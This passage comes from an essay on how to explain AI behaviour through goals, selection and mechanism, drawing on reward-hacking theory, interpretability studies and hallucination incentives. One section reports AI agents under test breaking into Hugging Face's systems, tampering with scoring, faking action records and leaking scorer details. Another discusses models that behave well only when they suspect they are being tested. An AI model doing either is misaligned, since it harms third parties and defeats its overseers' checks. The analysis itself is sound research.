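η*R*∇log π(*a* | *s*)

where η is the step size, *R* is the reward that followed, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent gave to action *a* in situation *s*. The gradient gives the change in the weights that would make the action more likely, and the reward determines how large the change is. Nothing in the formula requires the agent to know about *R* or care about it. If an agent jumps over a pit and later gets the coin, the update strengthens whatever made it jump, whether that was a tendency to seek coins, to run right or to seek reward.

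The argument shows that a selected effect need not become a goal. Natural selection likewise favoured animals that left many descendants, but a fawn doesn't think about descendants when it lies still. The argument leaves open whether training can produce a reward optimiser. A language model may have been trained on many texts about reinforcement learning, and if it worked out what earns reward and acted accordingly, the same formula would strengthen that tendency too. In 2023 Turner added a note saying that his essay concerned methods like REINFORCE, which adjust the agent directly. Some other systems learn to predict rewards and then search for the actions with the highest predicted reward, so it is more natural to say that they aim at reward.

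Goals are also hard to identify because we ascribe them together with beliefs. An agent that wanted reward, and wrongly believed that the reward was always at the end of the level, would run past the coin just as the CoinRun agents did. Ascribing that belief to such a simple system seems unnecessary, because "it runs to the end" predicts the same behaviour. But beliefs may greatly affect what a system does if it can read its instructions and reason about who will judge its work.

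### Different motives that training could keep

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen, 2025) describes which goals training might favour. Mallen uses *cognitive patterns* to mean computations in a model that influence what it does. He expects a trained model to have the patterns that training kept because of the behaviour they produced. This is close to Wright's condition on functions, but Mallen uses it to predict traits as well as to explain them.

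A *motivation*, in Mallen's sense, is a pattern that favours the actions the model expects to lead to a certain result. To estimate how strongly training would favour a motivation, he draws a diagram of causes and effects and asks whether pursuing the result would also tend to make the motivation survive. Suppose a model wants a high number in the log file that records its reward. If it can get one only by doing the task well, training will strengthen this motivation. But if it can edit the file without affecting the reward that training uses, editing the file won't strengthen anything.

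Several quite different motivations do equally well by this test, or nearly so. For a model that writes programs, they include the following:

| What the model pursues | Why training might keep this motivation | What it would do if developers credibly offered a high reward for useless work |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Getting reward strengthens it | Accept the offer |
| Its own influence after release | It does whatever will get it through training | Refuse, if accepting might lead developers to correct it |
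| A distant goal that needs such influence, such as making paperclips | It performs well in order to be released | Probably refuse, for the same reason |
| A mixture of narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing graders | Each aim raises the reward in some of the training tasks | Depends on the mixture |

The motivation that developers intended may do worse than any of these. If the tests contain mistakes, a model motivated only to write correct programs will sometimes lose reward that a model would get by writing whatever passes. Training can still produce intended motivations, because it doesn't always find the motivation that would earn the most reward, and because some motivations may be easier for the model to learn. Mallen compares this to Bayesian reasoning, with the selection pressure as the evidence and the model's starting tendencies as the prior. When several motivations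 would produce the same behaviour throughout training, the prior determines which one the model learns.

Mallen's model is therefore better at ruling out motivations than at identifying which one a trained system has. He develops the point in a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. A system that hacks its reward might have reward itself as its goal, or several narrow habits that happened to be rewarded in training. The difference could matter a great deal if the system became more capable, because a competent reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward in situations that the habits don't cover. Mallen also admits that his model leaves out reflection. A system that thinks about its own aims may change them for reasons that have little to do with what training rewarded.

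He adds that attributing a motivation to a system is only a way to model how its outputs depend on its inputs, and doesn't imply that anything inside it resembles a desire. On this view, which is very like Dennett's, two models with different motivations must behave differently in at least some possible situation. The offer of reward for useless work is meant to create such a situation. But a model that wanted to keep its influence would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test, so a test can distinguish it from a well-meaning model only if it doesn't realise it is being tested.

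### An attack explained by its purpose

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test would score them.

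This conclusion ascribes a goal, and it depends heavily on a belief. The agents' task was to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". For many of them, this was impossible. They soon found another way to calculate the flag. We would expect an agent that wanted a passing score to submit it and stop, but they spent days trying to tamper with records, programs and the scoring process.

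The agents' written reasoning resolves the puzzle. Like many recent models, the agents write out a long chain of thought before acting, and in it they repeatedly said that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They had inferred this from a paper about the test. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flag they had calculated. A goal of passing predicts the agents' behaviour fairly well when combined with their false belief about the scoring, but not when combined with a true one.

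To find out why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts of 100 that joined during the busiest hour and tag each with every motive it expressed. The most common tags were these:

| Motive | Agents with this tag, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts in private data | 89 |
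| Obtaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |

The language model labelled the main motive as understanding the scorer or getting its code for about 60% of the agents, and as finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might read old records to learn how the scorer had treated them. They also didn't have time to check the tags carefully. The finding that nearly all the agents were interested in the scorer seems more reliable than the exact split between main motives.

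Some of the evidence came from what the agents did, not from what they said about their motives. They set up automatic signals that would go off when the scorer ran and send information about it to other agents. They also built tools for faking the record of their own actions. It is hard to see why they would do either unless they expected something to inspect their work.

A simple wish to pass explains other behaviour less well. Many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but might help the other agents. In their reasoning, they described this as helping their peers. One researcher noted that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behaviour. That would be an explanation by selection, but the investigation's terms excluded how the behaviour arose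 in training, so it also doesn't settle whether the agents aimed at reward in Turner's sense. An agent might try to fool a scorer because it wants reward, or because training strengthened a habit of persisting until something counts as a success.

### How far to trust the agents' reasoning

A chain of thought is text that a model produces, and each new word depends on the text before it. A plan written there can therefore affect what the model does. This makes a chain of thought better evidence of a purpose than an explanation the model gives after acting, though reading it is not the same as examining the model's weights or activations.

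A model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A motive that recurs in a model's reasoning and fits what the model does is probably real, but other motives may have influenced the model without appearing there.

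This asymmetry affects how we should read the findings about Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found many passages about fooling the automatic scorer but only rare, weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. The first finding is strong evidence that the agents were concerned about the scorer. The second is weaker evidence that they weren't trying to deceive people, because the searches could have missed clearer cases, as Wijk and colleagues caution.

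The agents had also falsified some of the evidence, with a faked action or result in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, although the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious experiments. A search for agents that planned to manipulate their own chains of thought found none. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their chains of thought, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on those. If so, the agents' reasoning may have been a more reliable record than the list of their actions, but only because they had no reason to disguise it.

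Another problem was that Wijk and colleagues relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarise the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens. These copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the copies they used had misled them. Outside readers have even less evidence, because OpenAI allowed the report to quote only thirty passages of reasoning directly and required paraphrases of the others.

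The explanation makes a prediction that doesn't depend on how anyone reads the transcripts. If the agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked, far fewer should attack it when the instructions accurately describe the scoring. Researchers could run the same test in a sealed copy of the environment, with and without that description. They couldn't easily do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI deactivated it after the incident and restricted its own researchers' access.

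## When different internal workings produce the same behaviour

Explanations by goal, task or selection all cite something that a system achieves, and usually more than one mechanism could achieve it. Philosophers who argue from multiple realisation treat this as an advantage, because one explanation can cover systems that work differently inside. In *The Logic of Functional Analysis* (1959), Carl Hempel treated it as a defect, because such an explanation doesn't show why a system has the mechanism it has.

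### Hempel's objection

Hempel was discussing a method common in physiology and anthropology. As McLaughlin explains in *Basic Positions in Philosophy of Science* (2009), researchers who use it study a part of a living thing or a society by looking at its role in the whole. The reasoning Hempel criticised goes roughly like this:

1. This animal is healthy.
2. An animal stays healthy only if something circulates its blood.
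3. A beating heart would circulate its blood.
4. Therefore, this animal has a beating heart.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because an artificial pump would also circulate the blood. The premises show only that the animal has a heart or a *functional equivalent*, meaning something else that does the same job. We could repair the argument by adding that nothing else could do the job, but that is seldom true.

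*Functional explanation and the problem of functional equivalence* argues that the problem also affects accounts of selected function, even though they appeal to a trait's history and don't try to deduce that the trait must exist. If a trait's function explains why the trait is common, it has to explain why that trait is common rather than an equivalent one. Makers of alarm clocks kept fitting loud buzzers because loud buzzers woke people, but bells would have woken people too. The history explains why loud buzzers became more common than the quiet ones that makers had tried. If nobody tried bells, or if bells worked just as well, it doesn't explain why the clocks have buzzers rather than bells.

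So the objection defeats functional explanations of why a system has one structure rather than an equivalent one, but not of why it behaves as it does. For example, a network may answer "8" to 3 + 5 because training rewarded correct sums, whichever method of addition it uses. Explanations like this withstand the objection as long as the equivalent structures do behave alike, which can be hard to establish.

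### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *modular addition*, numbers wrap round as they do on a clock face, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add on a clock face with 59 numbers. They found two methods, each of which got every sum right. Both are easier to follow on an ordinary clock face, where each hour takes up 30°.

The *clock* algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds angles. The number 3 is at 90° and 5 is at 150°, which add up to 240°, the position of 8. The network stores each number as a point on a circle, so it must multiply coordinates to add the angles, as in the formula cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

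The *pizza* algorithm works inside the circle:

1. Find the point halfway between 3 and 5. It lies in the direction of 4, about 0.87 of the way from the centre to the rim.
2. Double the direction. Twice 4 is 8.

This also works when the halfway point is on the other side of the dial. The point halfway between 9 and 11 lies in the direction of 10, and twice 10 is 20, which is 8 on the dial. Every pair that adds up to 8 has its halfway point on the line through 4 and 10, so the answer 8 corresponds to two thin slices on opposite sides of the pizza.

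Each network gives every possible answer *c* a score and picks the highest. If *a* and *b* are the numbers to be added and θ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are

clock: cos(θ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(θ(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(θ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. It is the same for every *c*, so the same answer scores highest unless the factor is zero, but the size of that answer's lead depends on the factor. The probabilities below are based on the assumption that a network multiplies its scores by 20 and converts them with the exponential formula that attention heads use for their weights.

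| Sum | Clock's score for 8 | Pizza's score for 8 | Clock's probability for 8 | Pizza's probability for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 88% |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 | 88% | 84% |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.50 | 88% | 65% |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 | 88% | 8% |

The pizza method fails completely on 1 + 7, because the point halfway between the two numbers is the centre of the dial, which has no direction. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a dial of 59, but some pairs come close. The networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle was closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell from 100% to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%.

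Whether the two complete networks behave the same way depends on what we measure. They give the same answers to all 3,481 sums, but the pizza network's score for the correct answer depends heavily on how far apart the two numbers are, while the clock network's score does not. We could therefore tell the networks apart by their scores, at least if we thought to sort the sums by that distance.

The experiment also shows that architecture can answer Hempel's question about structure. The two networks had the same task and the same data, but one used the clock method and the other used the pizza method because their architectures differed. Attention heads can multiply, which the clock method requires. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from neurons that pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of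 attention from none to normal, the networks switched from the pizza method to the clock method at a fairly sharp boundary.

These two methods aren't the only possibilities. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the others for later study.

### Whether there are two algorithms or one

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clock and pizza are two versions of the same algorithm, which they call the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem*.

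On a dial of 12, we can use the theorem to replace one sum with two easier ones, because 12 = 3 × 4. When divided by 3, the numbers 3 and 5 leave remainders of 0 and 2, so their sum leaves 2 and the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. When divided by 4, they leave 3 and 1, so their sum leaves 0 and the answer must be 4, 8 or 12. The answer is 8, because it is the only number on both lists.

A dial of 59 can't be divided this way, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues found that networks do something similar with approximate lists. Each neuron responds to numbers that recur at roughly regular intervals round the dial. Groups of neurons with different intervals each narrow down the possible answers, and the correct answer is the one all the groups share. The theory predicts that the number of different intervals grows only with the logarithm of the size of the dial, so a dial a thousand times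 larger needs only a few more. Clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention all followed this pattern. The main exception was the simplest kind, with one hidden layer and no learned representation of the numbers, which used every available interval.

McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a standard method of searching a network of points, which programmers can write in several ways. The shared algorithm explains why networks of different designs use so few intervals, but not why one network is less confident about numbers on opposite sides of the dial, because it leaves out how the network combines its two inputs. A description of the shared algorithm and a more detailed description of one network can both be true, so choosing the description that fits the question matters more than counting the algorithms.

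This partly answers Hempel, since structures that look like equivalents may share something that the task does explain. But researchers had to examine neurons in many networks to find out what the structures shared.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Researchers can test a network that adds numbers modulo 59 on every possible sum, but most models have far more possible inputs than anyone can test. Two methods that agree on all the usual inputs may then differ on new ones, which is why Páez worried about distribution shift.

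Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used the history of astronomy to study how different internal workings can produce the same behaviour. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. Under this law, the force between a planet and the sun is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. Someone who knows only Kepler's ellipses can predict orbits very well but can't calculate this force.

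Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. A natural explanation is that the model had learned Newton's law, since the simulations used that law.

To test this, they trained the model further on small amounts of data about force. A model that already tracked masses and distances as Newton's law requires should have needed few examples. But after training on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly. The researchers then gave it data from thousands of solar systems, searched for the formula that best matched its predictions, and found a different one for each of five samples. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model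 that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law, so the data contained enough information to find it.

In this test, Vafa and colleagues inferred something about how the model was organised from its behaviour alone, by looking at what it learned from extra training. The inference isn't conclusive, because the model might have represented force in a form that the extra training didn't use.

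A follow-up that did look inside makes the result easier to understand. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the original model and found that it represented even positions imprecisely. They then trained small transformers on simpler orbits and tried to read various quantities off the activations using weighted sums. The result depended on how many past positions the transformer could see:

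| Past positions available | Fit for gravitational force (1 is perfect) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Worse |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | Better |

A transformer given a long history of positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but together with the force they are enough to calculate the next position. The transformers that encoded the ellipse better also predicted orbits better, because fitting a curve to many points averages out errors. Training on orbits therefore gives no reason to expect a transformer to learn Newton's law, since the objective favours whatever predicts positions and ellipses predict them very well.

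The difference should matter for new inputs. If a comet passes close to Jupiter and changes course, an ellipse fitted to its whole history will be wrong, while a method based on its last two positions and the forces on it can still predict its path. Liu and colleagues speculate that there is an advantage of this general kind, but they didn't test it.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap between performance and organisation in models of the board game Othello. The models nearly always chose legal moves. But when the researchers trained a model further to report the position of every piece, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. It had kept about as much information as it needed to choose a legal move. This fits a careful task-based explanation better than the claim that the model had learned the whole board. Models that treated games as alike when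 they led to the same board also learned new tasks better, such as judging which colour had more pieces.

### Identical outputs and different later learning

Two networks can agree on every possible input and still respond differently to the same further training. Take two networks that multiply their input by two weights in turn. In the first, both weights are 1. In the second, they are 10 and 0.1. Both networks return their input unchanged, whatever it is. Now suppose we take one step of gradient descent to teach them to return 2 when the input is 1, using squared loss and a step size of 0.01:

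| | Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.02 and 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Second network | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.002 and 0.3 | 3.00 |

The first network has barely moved, and the second has overshot. Testing their outputs beforehand could not have revealed this difference. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses networks of this type and shows that solutions with the same outputs can also differ in how sensitive they are to noise.

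*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more striking example. Each network in the paper draws a single picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose the pictures they liked and the software produced variations on them. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

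The researchers also displayed each neuron's activity as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared in an early layer and lasted through later ones, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures were disorderly patchworks, and symmetry appeared only in the final image. When the researchers gradually changed single weights, some changes to the Picbreeder network opened the skull's mouth or made the skull wink, while changes to the trained network only distorted the image.

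Kumar and colleagues call a network's organisation "unified" and "factored" when the network stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the opposite "fractured" and "entangled". They argue that fractured networks would be worse at learning new things, but their evidence comes mainly from changing weights one at a time.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), two of the same researchers, later tested the claim about learning more directly in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained both kinds of network on only part of a picture, such as the area around the skull's mouth. They trained each network to open the mouth and then close it, repeated this 30 times, and checked what happened to the rest of the face. The Picbreeder network kept the face largely intact, while the conventionally trained network gradually corrupted it. Changes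 to pictures of a butterfly and an apple gave similar results.

The advantage disappeared when the change didn't suit the network's organisation. If the researchers painted an X on one side of the skull, both kinds of network forgot a lot. In a simpler experiment, they built a network by hand to compute |*x*| as max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*), so that it handled the left and right sides together. It withstood training on the right side alone if the slope changed in small steps. When the new target was an unrelated zigzag, it forgot more than conventionally trained networks did. So we can use a network's organisation to predict how it will respond to further training only if we also know what that training will be.

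It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, a 2020 language model, which correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered ten every time when adding three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They take this as a sign that GPT-3 had separate mechanisms for adding different things. But a single imperfect mechanism that is sensitive to common phrases could produce the same mistakes, as McCoy and colleagues found with ciphers. Kumar and colleagues also accept that such mistakes may disappear from larger models even if the fractured organisation remains, which makes their hypothesis hard to test by observing behaviour.

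The skull also complicates Hempel's objection. The task of drawing a skull doesn't explain why the Picbreeder network has a tidy organisation, since an untidy one draws the same skull. But selection on Picbreeder probably also favoured networks in which small changes had orderly effects, because visitors could continue only from networks whose variations included something worth choosing. A functional explanation of the tidy organisation may therefore still be possible, if it cites an effect that the untidy equivalents don't share.

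### Whether looking inside settles the matter

Even examining a network's weights and activations may not reveal which of several possible mechanisms explains its behaviour. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. The networks learned simple logical functions, such as answering "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is "yes". In every case, more than one explanation met the standards that interpretability researchers normally use. Several different circuits within one network could reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation.

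For example, a network might do the same calculation twice, in two groups of neurons, and use whichever result is available. Researchers who delete either group will find that the other reproduces the behaviour. Or a neuron might be active only when both of its inputs are active. It computes "and" if activity means "true". If activity means "false", the same neuron computes "or", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false.

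The and/or case is mostly a choice of notation, and it isn't a problem for predicting what the network will do. The case of the two groups is more serious, because repairing one group may leave the behaviour unchanged.

Méloux and colleagues also found that several algorithms could pass a stricter test, in which researchers match the steps of an algorithm to activations and then change those activations. Suppose we think a network adds 3 + 5 + 2 by first working out 3 + 5. We find the activations that seem to store the 8 and replace them with the ones from a run that begins with 4 + 5. If the network now answers 11 rather than 10, that supports our account. Researchers call a match that passes this test a *causal abstraction*.

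The test depends on how we match activations to steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the matching can be as complicated as we like, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. Roughly, this is because a complicated enough matching can do the calculation itself. As long as the activations still contain the three numbers, the matching could extract them, calculate 3 + 5 or 5 + 2, and convert the result back into activations, so the steps would be in the matching rather than in the network.

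Most researchers avoid this by allowing only *linear* translations, which read each quantity as a weighted sum of activations. This rules out the worst cases, but it assumes that networks store information in that form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks that stored sequences in a form no weighted sum could read. It also reports that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores quantities affecting its output in such a form. The assumption about the model's internals therefore seems reasonable for now, though examining those internals doesn't fully justify it.

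These results count against treating one successful match as proof, but some mechanistic explanations are still better than others. Zhong and colleagues supported the pizza algorithm with a short formula for the network's outputs, not a flexible translation. Once they had isolated a single circle, the formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. They also found that changing the architecture changed which algorithm appeared. Someone could still describe the pizza network as a clock by using a sufficiently elaborate translation, but no one could have predicted either result from that description.

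### What each kind of evidence can rule out

Neither behaviour nor internal evidence is likely to rule out every explanation but one, so it is more useful to ask which explanations each can rule out.

| Evidence | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Methods that would have answered a tested question differently | Methods that agree on every tested question |
| Probabilities or scores | Methods with a different pattern of confidence, such as clock when confidence falls with distance | Methods with the same pattern |
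| Learning after further training | The claim that a model readily applies a principle, such as Newton's law, to new tasks | Whether the model represents the principle in a form that the training didn't reach |
| Reading activations | Methods that need information the activations don't contain | Whether the model uses the information they do contain |
| Changing or removing components | The claim that a behaviour needs a component, if the behaviour survives without it | Which of several redundant components normally does the work |

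How much we need the internal evidence depends partly on how many inputs we can test. If we only want to know whether a network adds correctly on a dial of 59, we can try every sum, and it doesn't matter whether the network uses clock or pizza. Nobody can test every input to a model of orbits, let alone a language model, so a difference in mechanism may first show up on an input that matters. The CoinRun agents, for example, seemed to be pursuing the coin until researchers moved it.

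It also depends on whether anyone will change the model. Developers routinely train language models further after testing them, and the skull networks show that even a complete record of a network's outputs may not be enough to predict how further training will change it.

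## Two explanations of why language models invent facts

The skull and clock networks were small enough to study almost completely. Large language models have a well-known habit of inventing facts and stating them confidently, which researchers have also explained both functionally and mechanistically. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when he was born. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these *hallucinations*.

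Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, explain hallucinations in terms of what training and testing reward, without describing any model's internal workings. Other researchers have looked for the parts of a model that make it answer or decline.

### Why a well-trained model makes errors

The first part of the functional account is a task-based explanation that concerns *pretraining*, the initial stage of training on next-token prediction. On the generous assumption that the training text contains no errors, the question is whether a model that learned it well would still produce some.

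Kalai and colleagues answer by comparing two tasks, producing true statements and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the second task in a crude way, because it gives every statement a probability. We label a statement "valid" if its probability is above a threshold and "invalid" if it isn't. We then test these labels on a mixture in which half the statements come from the training text and half are random errors. If *V* is the set of valid statements, *E* is the set of plausible errors, and the threshold is 1/|*E*|, then

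error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where the error rate is how often the model produces an error, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. To find δ, we add up the probability that the model gives to all the statements above the threshold, and compare this with how often those statements occur in the training text.

A numerical example shows the main step in the proof. Suppose the threshold wrongly rejects true statements that make up 30% of the training text. A calibrated model also gives about 30% of its probability to statements below the threshold. Each of these statements gets at most 1/|*E*|, so if few of them are true, nearly all of the 30% goes to errors. The misclassification rate is 15% because true statements are half of the test, which is why the formula doubles it.

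For one person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the training text always gives the date, the formula works out like this for four imaginary models:

| What the model does | Misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all 365 dates the same probability | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
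| Knows only that the date is one of 91 in autumn | 12.4% | 0 | 24% | 98.9% |
| Always gives the right date | 0% | 0 | None | 0% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | None | 0% |

The second model shows that the bound can be far below the true error rate. The last model makes no errors, but it is a bad model of the training text, which never contains "I don't know". Pretraining discourages models like this. If a model gives the statements above the threshold too little total probability, raising all their probabilities together lowers the loss, so training tends to make δ small.

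Pretraining therefore doesn't reward false dates as such. If a model has no information about a birthday, the best it can do is spread its probability evenly over the year, for a loss of −log(1/365) ≈ 5.9. A false date appears when someone asks the model to produce a date from that spread.

### Facts that appear once

Some facts, such as the spelling of plurals, follow patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't, so a model has to learn each one separately. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate of hallucination after pretraining should be at least roughly the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays.

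A model may well have memorised the once-seen facts. They matter because they indicate how many other facts are missing, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times, with four mentions of Ann's, three of Ben's and one each of Cal's, Dee's and Eve's. Three of the ten mentions are of people who appear only once, so we can estimate that about three in ten future mentions will be of someone new. A model that imitates the text will state dates for new people about as often as the text does, and it has to guess those dates.

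The exact bound also subtracts 2/|*E*|, δ, and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. The last term is large when there are few training examples. With a million examples it is about 0.12, which would reduce the 20% to less than 8%. With a hundred million it is about 0.015. Kalai and colleagues also describe a procedure that achieves an error rate close to the bound with δ = 0, so for arbitrary facts the bound can't be much higher.

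The result holds even if the training text includes many honest statements that someone's birthday is unknown. It is also consistent with models rarely getting national capitals wrong, because the text mentions capitals so often.

### Why guessing survives later training

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to stop them from inventing facts. Kalai and colleagues think hallucinations persist despite this because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. Students guess on such exams for the same reason.

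If a wrong answer loses *L* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Guess only if the chance of being right is above | Average score for a 20% guess | Average score for an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.2 | 0.2 |
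| 9 | 90% | −7.0 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later version in *Nature*.)

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to existing tests and stating the penalty in each question, rather than creating more hallucination tests that developers can ignore.

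The argument explains why a model would guess, but it explains less well why the model would sound sure. A grader that checks only the date would give the same mark to "30 September" and "possibly 30 September". The confident tone may have another cause, such as the preferences of people who rate answers.

It also needs the kind of feedback process Elster demanded, because a published benchmark score doesn't change a model's weights. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes the reward that shapes a model during training from the later choice of which models to release. Both could favour guessing, but the reward acts on the weights directly, while the release choice acts through developers who want high scores. Kalai and colleagues rely mostly on the second, claiming that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms with the scores in mind. That is plausible, but their theorem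 doesn't establish it.

### Experiments on the incentive to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether scoring affects which version of a model looks better in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper. They gave four leading models from late 2025 a set of 4,326 factual questions, then tried a simple remedy for hallucination. Each model answered twice, judged whether its answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they weren't.

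| Model | Accuracy without the remedy | Accuracy with it | Score without the remedy, if errors cost 1 | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The remedy reduced every model's errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. In the last two columns, the questions stated how the researchers would score the answers. This affected the models' answers somewhat. When the penalty for an error was 1, GPT-5 without the remedy scored 0.05 if the question didn't mention the scoring and 0.18 if it did. But when the penalty was 3 or 9, all four models without the remedy scored below zero even though the question stated the penalty, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

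These results show that accuracy scores can discourage developers from adopting a remedy, but not that the scores made the models guess in the first place. To test that, researchers have to change what training rewards.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind. The researchers added a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning and varied its size. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without badly damaging performance, particularly in larger models. This is good evidence that the reward affects how often a model guesses, because the researchers changed the reward themselves.

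*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) provides weaker evidence from existing models. It tested models on unanswerable questions, with a search tool that reported finding no answer instead of returning irrelevant passages. This raised the average share of questions that three models declined from 24.4% to 83.7%. Search-R1, whose training had never rewarded "unknown", declined less than 1% of the time. That fits the incentive account, but Search-R1 is only one model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also declined only 3.2% of the time on average, and an instruction in the prompt worked better on them than the tool's message. We don't know what rewards Anthropic used for those two, so we can't tell whether their training gave them the same incentive to guess.

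### Assumptions and objections

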